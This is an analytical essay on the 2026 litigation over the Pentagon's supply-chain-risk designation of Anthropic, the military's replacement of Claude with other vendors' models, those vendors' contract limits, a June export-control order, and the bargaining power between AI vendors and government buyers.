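The D.C. Circuit had taken a different view early on, refusing on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case went on. According to Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the court's description of Anthropic's refusal as "the impetus for the determination". The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News, 2026), although it settled only whether the designation would stay in force during the case.

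The judges were probably right that the harm was contained. Anthropic had told Lin that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government pointed to April and June reports that the company's revenue was rising, but Lin gave these little weight because her injunction was in force by then. However, the injunction did not cover the designation under the 2018 law, so Anthropic apparently grew while that designation remained in effect. The ban on civilian agencies and the boycott were the larger threats to its business.

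At the May argument, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25 they upheld the designation in an opinion written by Katsas, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny summarizes the opinion at length.

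The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Katsas was willing to assume that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but read the definition as covering the company's conduct anyway.

Anthropic replied that it has no back door or kill switch. The court accepted that a deployed model does not change but was concerned about the next version. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new model, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority therefore read manipulation to include training a new version in a way that restricts what it will do. Lin had considered the same risk and found it far from urgent, since the Pentagon controls when a new model is deployed.

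This reading of "manipulation" would cover every major AI developer, including OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, because they all train their models to decline some requests. A model that refuses to explain nerve agents denies its user a function, just as one that refuses to select targets does. Only the law's other conditions would then limit its scope, mainly the requirement that less intrusive measures not be reasonably available.

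But the majority applied that condition leniently too. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining each contractor's use of Claude. An obvious alternative was to stop buying from Anthropic and ban Claude in the contracts where it mattered. The government told Lin that ordinary procurement powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor, a concern Michael had not raised in his memorandum.

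The majority found that any error in notice was harmless. The Pentagon sent its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider. That process offers limited reassurance, because Hegseth had already announced that his decision was final. But his stubbornness also makes it more likely that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing, which would make the error harmless.

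The majority also held that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to act first and hear Anthropic afterward. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while telling its contractors to stop. The Pentagon could answer that abruptly removing a model from live operations would be more dangerous than phasing it out. That explains the slow removal, but not why the department could not wait 30 days to hear the company first.

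### Speech or a contract term

Both courts agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the government had harmed the company, but they disagreed about what caused the harm. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. The majority noted that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and that it kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only after Amodei refused the term, so the majority considered the dispute "contractual" at heart. It treated Hegseth's insults as "pungent" rhetoric of little legal weight.

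The timing does not show whether the government punished Anthropic for refusing the term or for criticizing the demand publicly. Amodei did both in the same statement on February 26, and the punishment followed the next day. Separating the two causes would require a vendor that refused quietly, or one that signed and then complained in public, and the record contains neither.

Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argued in March, with some caveats, that refusing a term is not itself speech. It compared Anthropic with religious employers who did not want to provide insurance that covers contraception. Those employers relied mainly on a statute protecting religious freedom, and AI companies have no equivalent statute protecting their own principles.

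Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term probably triggered the government's response, and its public defiance probably determined the scale of that response. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which the refusal can explain fairly well. Judge Lin was also reviewing a government-wide ban on Anthropic and a boycott by private companies, which the refusal can't explain.

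### Henderson's dissent

Henderson concluded that the 2018 law did not authorize the designation, so she never reached the First Amendment. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it. Because the list includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she thought the last verb must also mean something intentionally subversive and deceptive. The law did not reach "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. (Clearinghouse's summary of the case has this backwards: it reports her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition.)

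On the majority's reading, any deliberate change to a product can count as manipulation, so Congress had no need to list the malicious ones separately. Her reading avoids this problem. The best argument against her is that Congress kept most of the 2010 law's wording in 2018 but replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", and judges normally assume that such changes mean something. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while the legislative history points to a different set of threats. That history helps show what worried Congress, but legislators often choose words that cover more than the problem they had in mind.

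Henderson was also concerned that whoever replaces Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". A vendor that drops a restriction to avoid that designation might never say so, and no court would hear about it.

### How both rulings can stand

The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the 2010 law's narrower definition. It held that those conclusions did not control its own review, because Congress had given it exclusive authority over challenges under the 2018 law. A secretary can therefore designate a company under both laws on the same day, for the same reasons, and act lawfully under only one of them.

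Suppose a software company uses Claude in three products: one for supermarkets, one for the Department of Agriculture and one for the Army. Hegseth's February 27 post would have forced it to drop Anthropic altogether or lose its military business. After Lin's ruling, it can keep Claude in the supermarket product, and the Department of Agriculture can buy the product made for it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling requires the company to remove Claude from the Army product. The rulings therefore left Anthropic with most of its market but let the Pentagon keep Claude out of the products it buys, which was the power it most needed.

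The "no quarrel" passage does not resolve every conflict between the two rulings. The courts drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive from the same social media post and largely the same emails. They also disagreed about whether the Pentagon could act first and hear the company afterward. Neither court can overrule the other, so these conflicts will last until a higher court takes them up or one of the rulings is overturned on appeal.

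### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. It also relies on the conflict with Lin's ruling.

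Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Clearinghouse's copy of the docket lists about 15 briefs for Anthropic from the spring, including one by employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, and only one, Thayer's, for the government. The number of briefs reflects organized support and is weak evidence of how judges will vote.

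A full-court rehearing requires a majority vote of the active judges, and appeals courts rarely grant one. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, nevertheless thinks it likely here, because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Morse chose them for their outcome. Still, the split panel and the conflict with Lin's ruling make this case a better candidate than most. Granting a rehearing would normally cancel the panel's judgment but would probably not lift the designation, because the court declined in April to suspend it and would have to decide that question again.

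In the California case, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment. The rehearing petition was apparently still pending in early December, so the exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force.

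## What happened when the Pentagon replaced a vendor

The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude is the closest thing yet to a natural experiment on vendor leverage. The Pentagon removed Claude, the main language model on its classified networks, over two contractual limits and bought other models. The results show whether the replacement vendors' contracts kept those limits and whether the Pentagon's work suffered. The experiment is messy, though, because Anthropic cooperated with the removal and every vendor's models improved during the seven months the removal took.

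### The removal order

Trump and Hegseth each allowed a six-month transition, which would have ended on August 27, 2026. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered all units to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days. The order affected systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Claude on Pentagon work. This demand was much narrower than the one in Hegseth's post, where he had told them to end all business with Anthropic.

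Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo, dated April 2, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline from September 2 to September 29. It was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Judge Lin had blocked one of the designations a week earlier, which probably explains the missing phrase and perhaps the new memo.

In July, TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory had told contractors to finish removing Anthropic by September 1, and presented this as a sign that the removal was speeding up. But September 1 is 180 days after March 5, the date the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives for the first memo, so the laboratory may have been following the old deadline.

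Only Davies could grant exemptions. According to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), she required that the work be "mission-critical" and have "no viable alternative", and that the unit submit a plan for limiting the risk. The Pentagon has not published the number of exemptions. That number would be a good measure of dependence, since each exempted unit had shown, by the Pentagon's own test, that it could not do without Claude.

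In September, Michael expected the remaining tenth or so of the classified work to move by the end of the month, according to Vincent. The D.C. Circuit upheld the blacklisting four days before the deadline, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. On October 5, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. (The article puts the delay at about two months, but the dates suggest something closer to five weeks.)

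The removal therefore seems to be complete, apart from any work that Davies exempted and the unresolved case of the National Security Agency.

### What Palantir had to rebuild

The Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analyzing intelligence and choosing targets, was probably the hardest system to change. It used prompts and workflows that engineers had built with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, according to a Reuters report in ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

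Palantir has not described the rebuilding, but software engineers know the general problem. Imagine a workflow that reads field reports, lists each vehicle's type, location and time, and sends the list to a map. The prompt is tailored to Claude, and the map software requires answers in a certain format. A new model might write coordinates differently, causing an error that someone would notice immediately. It might also merge two sightings that Claude would have kept separate, so that the map showed one tank where there were two. To find mistakes like the merged sightings, engineers have to run old reports through both models and compare the results.

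As an invented example, if Maven had 200 such workflows and engineers tested three candidate models on 50 old reports for each workflow, they would have 30,000 answers to check. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, a little more than a year's work for one person. The Pentagon could easily afford even ten times that much labor. Security approvals and the search for subtle errors more likely account for the months of delay. No figure for the total cost is public.

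Some users left early. On March 20 a Marine Corps colonel said that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). In September, Michael said that all the Palantir work had moved "months ago".

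The Pentagon used Claude in operations against Iran just after banning it, according to a CBS News report relayed in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026). Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, described Claude as a key part of the campaign because of its place in Maven. Some defense technology companies, by contrast, dropped Claude within days. A company can replace a model it mainly uses to write code more easily than an army can replace its targeting software during a bombing campaign.

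Anthropic had more potential leverage that week than at any time before or since, but did not use it. Amodei said it was a priority that troops not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations" (Fortune (2026)). He also had other reasons to cooperate, since Trump had threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences and Anthropic could not switch off the installed copies. The Pentagon has therefore learned what it takes to leave a cooperative vendor on a schedule the Pentagon chose. Suddenly losing Claude in the first week of the war would have been much harder to manage.

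### Whether the Pentagon lost capability

Officials and contractors say the Pentagon lost nothing by replacing Claude. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose weights anyone can download. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both".

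Neither man is neutral. Michael led the failed negotiations, and Sankar attributed Palantir's commercial growth to its customers' ability to switch models. Neither published error rates or task completion times from before and after the change.

Michael's comparison is also flawed because users were comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with a copy of Claude that may have dated from the winter, and a model six months newer ought to perform better. To measure what it lost through the exclusion, the Pentagon would have to compare ChatGPT with the Claude it would otherwise have had in September.

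One anonymous official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features in GenAI.mil, which does not let users build agents or connect a model to their email. Claude had never been on that portal, so the Pentagon's removal of Claude cannot explain the gap.

Sankar also said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. If those people worked 40-hour weeks, the labor fell from 4,000 hours to four. Palantir sells this software, so the figure deserves some skepticism. But if it is roughly right, the Pentagon depends heavily on having a capable model and much less on that model being Anthropic's. On the available evidence, replacing Claude took some months of engineering and caused no obvious lasting loss of capability.

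### Civilian agencies and Mythos

Most civilian agencies dropped Anthropic within days, and the district court's order lists their actions. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on February 27, and the Department of Homeland Security set up firewalls against it. State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work it funded that used Claude.

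This speed suggests that switching was easy, but it may also mean that agencies didn't assess the consequences first. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, but on March 2 it was still instructing staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Agencies could return after Lin's injunction on March 26, but there is no public count of how many did.

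On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program for using its new Mythos model in defensive cybersecurity, and later gave government partners access. The White House budget office began preparing rules that would let agencies use Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began deploying it, according to news reports in the court record. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services less than two months earlier.

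Davies's memo applied to all the Pentagon's systems, including the NSA's. The agency may have had an exemption, or officials may have thought the memo did not cover access for cybersecurity work. It is also unclear whether the NSA accepted Anthropic's usage policy. If it did, part of the Pentagon was using a model under the kind of conditions the Pentagon had publicly called intolerable.

The case suggests that the government enforced the ban where other vendors had an adequate substitute and relaxed it where Anthropic had something better. Officials also disagreed about the company. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

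### What the other vendors agreed to

The Pentagon had been pressing four companies to allow their AI to be used for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). xAI accepted this standard for classified systems in February and has published no comparable limits. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to let its AI be used for any lawful government purpose. Google's contract reportedly says its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no veto over lawful operations. The eight agreements the Pentagon announced in May repeat the lawful-use principle.

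OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, and it has published more of its terms than the others. The first version of the agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes. It required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment and surveillance statutes, and barred "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. It also barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control.

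All of these limits refer to rules the Pentagon already had. That matters because the Pentagon can already collect anything from social media posts to gun permits, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Under the first terms, an analyst could probably have searched purchased phone-location records if the agency's lawyers considered the search lawful.

Employees and customers protested, and within days OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language to the contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The new clause forbids intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and specifically covers tracking them with commercially purchased data, so the phone search would now appear to break the contract. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, could not use its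 services without a further change to the contract.

| OpenAI's limit | Introduced | Relation to existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence work must follow surveillance law | First terms | Repeats the law |
| No "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information | First terms | Adds little, because legal authorities define the constraints |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where human control is required | First terms | Repeats law and Pentagon policy |
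| No intentional surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data | Amendment | Goes beyond the law as agencies have interpreted it |
| No use by Pentagon intelligence agencies without a new agreement | Amendment | Goes beyond the law |
| Models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safeguards and cleared staff | First terms | Goes beyond the law |

Scientific American wrote that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's demand for unfettered flexibility and then hastily added the guardrails Anthropic had wanted. The first claim is harsh, since OpenAI's original terms did contain limits, though they restricted the Pentagon very little. The second is right about surveillance but not about weapons. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would have applied even where Pentagon policy allowed it, while OpenAI's contract defers to law and policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to those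 rules as they stood when it signed, so a later secretary could not loosen them for its models. Critics doubted that the published wording achieves this, because it gives a date only for the directive on autonomous weapons.

Lawyers could also argue about the surveillance amendment, which opens by saying that the limit is "consistent with applicable laws". The government might claim that the amendment therefore forbids only what those laws forbid, but its explicit mention of purchased data makes that argument weak. The word "intentionally" leaves a more serious gap, because it probably excludes Americans whose messages an agency picks up while spying on foreigners. OpenAI's clause is still stricter in one respect than the limit the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic, because it does not require surveillance to be "mass".

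### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI argued that how it deploys a model matters more than the wording of the contract. Its models run in data centers, not on drones or other field hardware. OpenAI operates its own filters, and employees with security clearances help oversee the work.

Keeping the model in the cloud prevents its use in some weapons. A drone that loses its radio link can't reach a data center, so an OpenAI model there can't guide it through the last minute of an attack. But software in a data center can pick a target and transmit the coordinates to a weapon. Maven shows that a model can be deeply involved in targeting while running entirely in the cloud.

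In a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said as "just straight up lies". Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI, and he later apologized for the memo's tone. But he had a point about the safeguards, because neither a model nor a filter can identify whose phones are in a table of coordinates.

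Yet OpenAI's arrangement, if it works as described, has one advantage over Anthropic's, because OpenAI's filters could in principle detect thousands of similar searches. Anthropic could not see prompts to Claude Gov or intervene, so it would not have noticed a breach of its firmer rules. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's filters also cover its models when Pentagon users reach them through Palantir's software, where Claude did much of its work.

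Even good safeguards on one model may not restrain a customer that can use several. Sankar said that people who build applications for the Pentagon choose which models to use. If OpenAI's terms forbid a search, a developer can select Grok instead. OpenAI's contract still limits surveillance, but the vendor with the fewest restrictions largely determines what the Pentagon as a whole can do.

### From one cloud to four

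An official told Vincent in August that the Pentagon now wants an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". The Pentagon had already learned the risks of relying on one vendor for cloud computing. In October 2019 it awarded the JEDI contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, to Microsoft alone. Officials had defended using a single supplier as simpler and faster. Amazon sued, claiming that President Trump's hostility toward its founder, Jeff Bezos, had influenced the award, and a judge stopped the work in February 2020. The Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021, leaving Amazon's claim unresolved.

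Its replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022, with a ceiling of $9 billion. The four companies compete for individual orders, so none of them can hold up the whole program by suing or walking away. Each system still runs mainly on the winning company's cloud. Contracts with all four make switching legally easy, but a team that has built on Amazon's databases needs time to re-engineer its system for Google's.

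The same goes for AI models. To have a usable backup, an agency has to keep a second model approved for the network, test it on current tasks and reserve computing capacity for it. Otherwise it has only a list of suppliers, which is of some use in a budget negotiation but little use during a missile attack.

### Models as replaceable parts

Wei and Shu would build that flexibility into a state-owned layer of software between users and commercial models. They want the state to control which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets each task, which version is in use, what limits apply, what the system records, and who gives final approval. Each model would return its analysis in a common format and could never issue a command directly. If a vendor withdrew, the layer would send the task to another model or fall back to a simpler way of working. Allies could use different models behind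 the same interface.

The replacement of Claude is a partial test of this design, because Palantir's software already sat between the Pentagon and the models. The Pentagon managed to switch, which supports the basic idea, but the switch took months. That suggests a common format is the easy part, since two models can both follow the format even if one merges two tanks into one and the other keeps them separate.

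The proposal also assumes that the state can take over "refusal logic" from the vendor. The state can add its own restrictions, but it can get around a trained refusal only by sending the request to another model, which fails if every vendor trains its models to refuse the same thing.

Palantir owns the layer in Maven, so the Pentagon has made the model replaceable with the help of a company that would be much harder to replace. Wei and Shu do not estimate what a state-owned layer would cost to build and maintain. Their design would also remove the vendor's rules as a check on the state. They would keep human reviewers and detailed records, but these restrain an agency only if someone outside it reads the records.

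### Holding the weights

Grogan goes further and argues for open-weight models on the grounds that they have caught up with the best commercial ones and that expensive pre-training (the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) gives a company no lasting lead.

The first claim was too strong when he made it in March 2026, and it is still wrong in December. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones. This hardly matters for summarizing reports, and Nemotron's place on Sankar's list shows that the Pentagon finds open models useful. But the NSA's use of Mythos is hard to explain if a free open-weight model would have worked as well. With a lag of several months, the Pentagon would also miss its goal of fielding the newest models within 30 days of release.

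For the second claim, Grogan relies heavily on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported a training cost of under $6 million for a model comparable to one of OpenAI's. He compares this with Amodei's forecast that leading companies would soon spend $5 billion to $10 billion on a training run, and concludes that DeepSeek trained its model for about a thousandth of the price. The comparison is misleading because DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run of its base model, leaving out earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases, and because Amodei was forecasting the cost of future, more capable models.

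Grogan's stronger argument is that much of a model's ability now comes from training after pre-training and from the tools around the model. He points out that OpenAI used less computing power to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. But this doesn't show that vendors have lost their advantage, because they also keep their later training methods and data secret. He concedes that proprietary data from particular deployments may still give a company a lead.

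A government that holds a model's weights needs chips and secure buildings to run it, and engineers who can retrain it when it falls behind. State-run hosting takes away the cloud provider's power to switch the model off, and it could work for a commercial model too if the developer agreed to hand over a copy. But the state then has to buy or build improvements that a vendor would otherwise have supplied.

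### The June 2026 export-control order

The U.S. government cut off Anthropic's customers more abruptly than any vendor had cut off the Pentagon. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). They did not return until July 1.

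DiMolfetta reported that the order required Anthropic only to limit foreign access. The company probably could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough to keep the service running for anyone. US export rules can treat access by a foreign citizen in the United States as an export, so blocking foreign internet addresses might not have been enough.

*Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (Kelley, 2026) reports that more than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter against the restrictions. They cited international competition and the need to patch weaknesses in computer networks. The need for patching suggests that the restrictions also hurt the United States, since American companies lost access to the models for the same 19 days.

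For months the Pentagon had argued in court that Anthropic might interrupt its service at a dangerous moment. The Commerce Department showed that the government could cause such an interruption itself, without a breach of contract or a dispute over military use. An agency running a model on an isolated network would have kept working, but customers of the hosted service were not protected.

Foreign governments are the most exposed. Contracting with OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic protects a European ministry from a dispute with one company, but Washington can give the same order to all three. A vendor's promise of uninterrupted service doesn't protect the ministry from such an order, because the vendor has to obey the US government. Grogan's proposal makes more sense for these customers than for the Pentagon, since a model that is several months behind but already on the ministry's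 own machines would have kept running through June.

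## Bargaining power and the argument over who sets limits

The Pentagon is worried about what economists call "hold-up." A buyer builds its operations around one supplier, switching becomes expensive, and the supplier then demands more than it could have at the start. The textbook example is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors in the 1920s and is said to have exploited GM's dependence until GM bought the company, though the economist Ronald Coase later examined the history and concluded that the hold-up never happened. The argument is still plausible without this example, and it applies to usage rules as well as prices.

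### How costly a restriction an agency will accept

Suppose Vendor A's model is worth $100 million a year to an agency, the best rival's model is worth $95 million, and switching costs $10 million. If the agency switches, it gets $95 million − $10 million = $85 million. If it stays and accepts a restriction that reduces the model's value by *r*, it gets $100 million − *r*. It therefore stays as long as *r* is $15 million or less, which is the difference in value between the two models plus the switching cost.

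Now the agency builds A's model into its software, writes hundreds of prompts for it and trains its staff on it. Switching costs rise to 40. Leaving is now worth only 55, so the agency will accept a restriction that reduces its benefit by 45. Vendor A's leverage has tripled, though the quality of the two vendors' models hasn't changed.

That 45 has to cover everything Vendor A wants. If it raises its price by 30, it can impose a restriction costing at most 15. A vendor that cares about its usage policy therefore has a reason to keep its prices down.

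The agency pays the switching cost once but bears the restriction every year. Over four years, leaving costs 40 plus 5 a year, or 60 in all, which averages 15 a year. An agency that plans four years ahead will therefore tolerate far less restriction than one that plans a single year ahead. In the first week of a war, however, the agency will not be planning that far ahead, and it stands to lose nearly the whole 100 if no substitute can be ready in time.

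ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* (2026), a podcast recorded four days into the Iran campaign, gives some idea of why changing vendors was hard for the Pentagon. Emmy Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that all the combatant commands, which direct US military operations, had the Maven Smart System, though some of what it does is move data without using AI. The political scientist Henry Farrell called today's AI "a bureaucratic technology", good for summarizing and translating. Probasco agreed and gave the daily report to the command center as one example.

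If they are right, a vendor's leverage over the use of its model in airstrikes may come largely from the agency's reliance on the same model for paperwork. An agency that could easily switch to another model for targeting would still have to rebuild its report-writing software, unless it had used different models for the two jobs from the start.

Hold-up can also run the other way. Anthropic spent 18 months on security vetting and trained special models for national security customers, and it could not recover that effort by selling to anyone else. The Pentagon signed an agreement with the company in July 2025 without objecting to its restrictions, then asked it to drop all of them in the fall. That looks a lot like a buyer raising its demands after the supplier has committed itself. (The Pentagon could reply that it was negotiating for something new, access through GenAI.mil.)

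The government feared that Anthropic would do the same to it. Axios reported that at the May hearing in the D.C. Circuit, government lawyer Sharon Swingle warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". The theory supports that fear, but Anthropic's record doesn't. The company's list of restrictions shrank to two as the Pentagon came to depend more on Claude.

### Permissive rivals and a customer that can punish

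Suppose the rival in the example, which had no restrictions, now has one that lowers its model's value to the agency by 20. Leaving Vendor A is then worth 95 − 20 − 10 = 65, so A can impose a restriction that reduces its own model's value by up to 35. If a third vendor offers a slightly worse model, worth 90, with no restrictions, leaving is worth 90 − 10 = 80, and A's limit falls to 20. One permissive company with a worse model thus takes away much of the leverage of two companies with better ones, and xAI was willing to be that permissive company in February.

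Two coalitions that included employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI asked their employers to join Anthropic in refusing unrestricted use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). If every vendor had refused, the Pentagon could not have gotten better terms from another one. But competitors that agree on the terms they will offer a customer risk an antitrust suit, and each gains by accepting terms the others refuse.

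Unlike ordinary customers, the government can also punish a vendor for refusing its terms. Suppose a vendor would lose 8 by turning down a contract and 20 by giving up its restriction, counting lost staff, lost customers and the founders' moral objections. It turns the contract down. If the government can also inflict damage of 50, refusing means a loss of 58, so the vendor gives in. But if the vendor expects the courts to undo the punishment four times out of five, the expected damage is only 10 and the expected loss from refusing is 18, so it still refuses.

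Court rulings therefore change the bargaining position of vendors that never go to court. Judge Lin's ruling made it easier for the next company to refuse, and the D.C. Circuit's made it harder.

When the government punishes a vendor, it also loses the vendor's product. On February 26 the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to DW, the German broadcaster. If that was true, Anthropic's limits on those two uses barely restricted the Pentagon, and it would be odd to give up the product to escape them.

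Perhaps officials expected to want those uses later, or took Swingle's worry about future limits seriously. They may also have wanted to influence the other vendors. A buyer negotiating with eight companies can gain more by making an example of one than it loses by replacing it, and Parnell's warning that "We will not let ANY company dictate" terms reads like a message to all of them. It isn't possible to tell from the public evidence which of these motives mattered.

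### Control of networks

Farrell is better known for his work with Abraham Newman on how states exploit other countries' dependence. In a 2019 article in International Security, they argued that global networks for money and information tend to develop a few hubs that nearly everyone has to use. A state with effective jurisdiction over a hub and suitable domestic institutions can use the hub against others, either by watching what passes through it or by cutting them off. In 2012, for instance, European sanctions forced SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to disconnect Iranian banks.

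The export-control order of June 2026 fits this account well. The US government had jurisdiction over Anthropic and already had export rules it could use, and foreign customers lost access to two models overnight.

A company facing its own government is a harder case. In *Choke Points*, Farrell and Newman (2020) quote the former NSA director Michael Hayden on why the United States coerced technology companies into sharing data that passed through servers on American soil. "This is a home game for us," he said. Those companies were the hub, and the state used them to reach other people. Anthropic had something the government needed, but it had no jurisdiction over anybody. It had a contract, which American courts interpret, and its customer could regulate or blacklist it. The government always met the theory's first condition, jurisdiction. The dispute was about the second, whether domestic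 institutions would let the government use its power over Anthropic. So far they have let it use some of that power but not all.

A language model is also a poor example of a network hub. Banks use SWIFT because other banks use it, but Claude does not become more useful to the Army when the Navy buys it. That makes a model easier to replace than a payment system. Maven is closer to a hub because the commands share it, so its supplier, Palantir, is probably the company best placed to cut off the Pentagon's access to a system it depends on.

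Farrell and Newman wrote in *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that other states had learned to use this kind of leverage on the United States. By their account, a defense agency should worry at least as much about which government can give its vendor orders as about what the vendor's usage policy forbids.

### Who answers for a war

None of this settles who ought to set the limits. The best-developed case against vendors comes from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer, its senior fellow for AI, wrote in August that the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people" and not to corporations seeking profit. O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, objected to leaving control of operations to "a private permission structure". (An amicus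 brief is an argument that an outsider submits to a court.)

If a defense secretary orders a reckless strike, Congress can question him and voters can remove the president who appointed him, but nobody outside Anthropic can vote out Dario Amodei. This argument applies whatever the company's values are. Even people who like Anthropic's two limits might object if a vendor whose chief executive opposed defending Taiwan wrote that position into its usage policy.

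But accountability depends on voters finding out what officials did. A strike is hard to hide for long, but people can't tell when the government searches purchased location records that include them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. AFPI's argument is therefore considerably stronger for weapons than for domestic surveillance. Anthropic also claimed to be defending democracy, saying that in a narrow set of cases AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values", according to DW.

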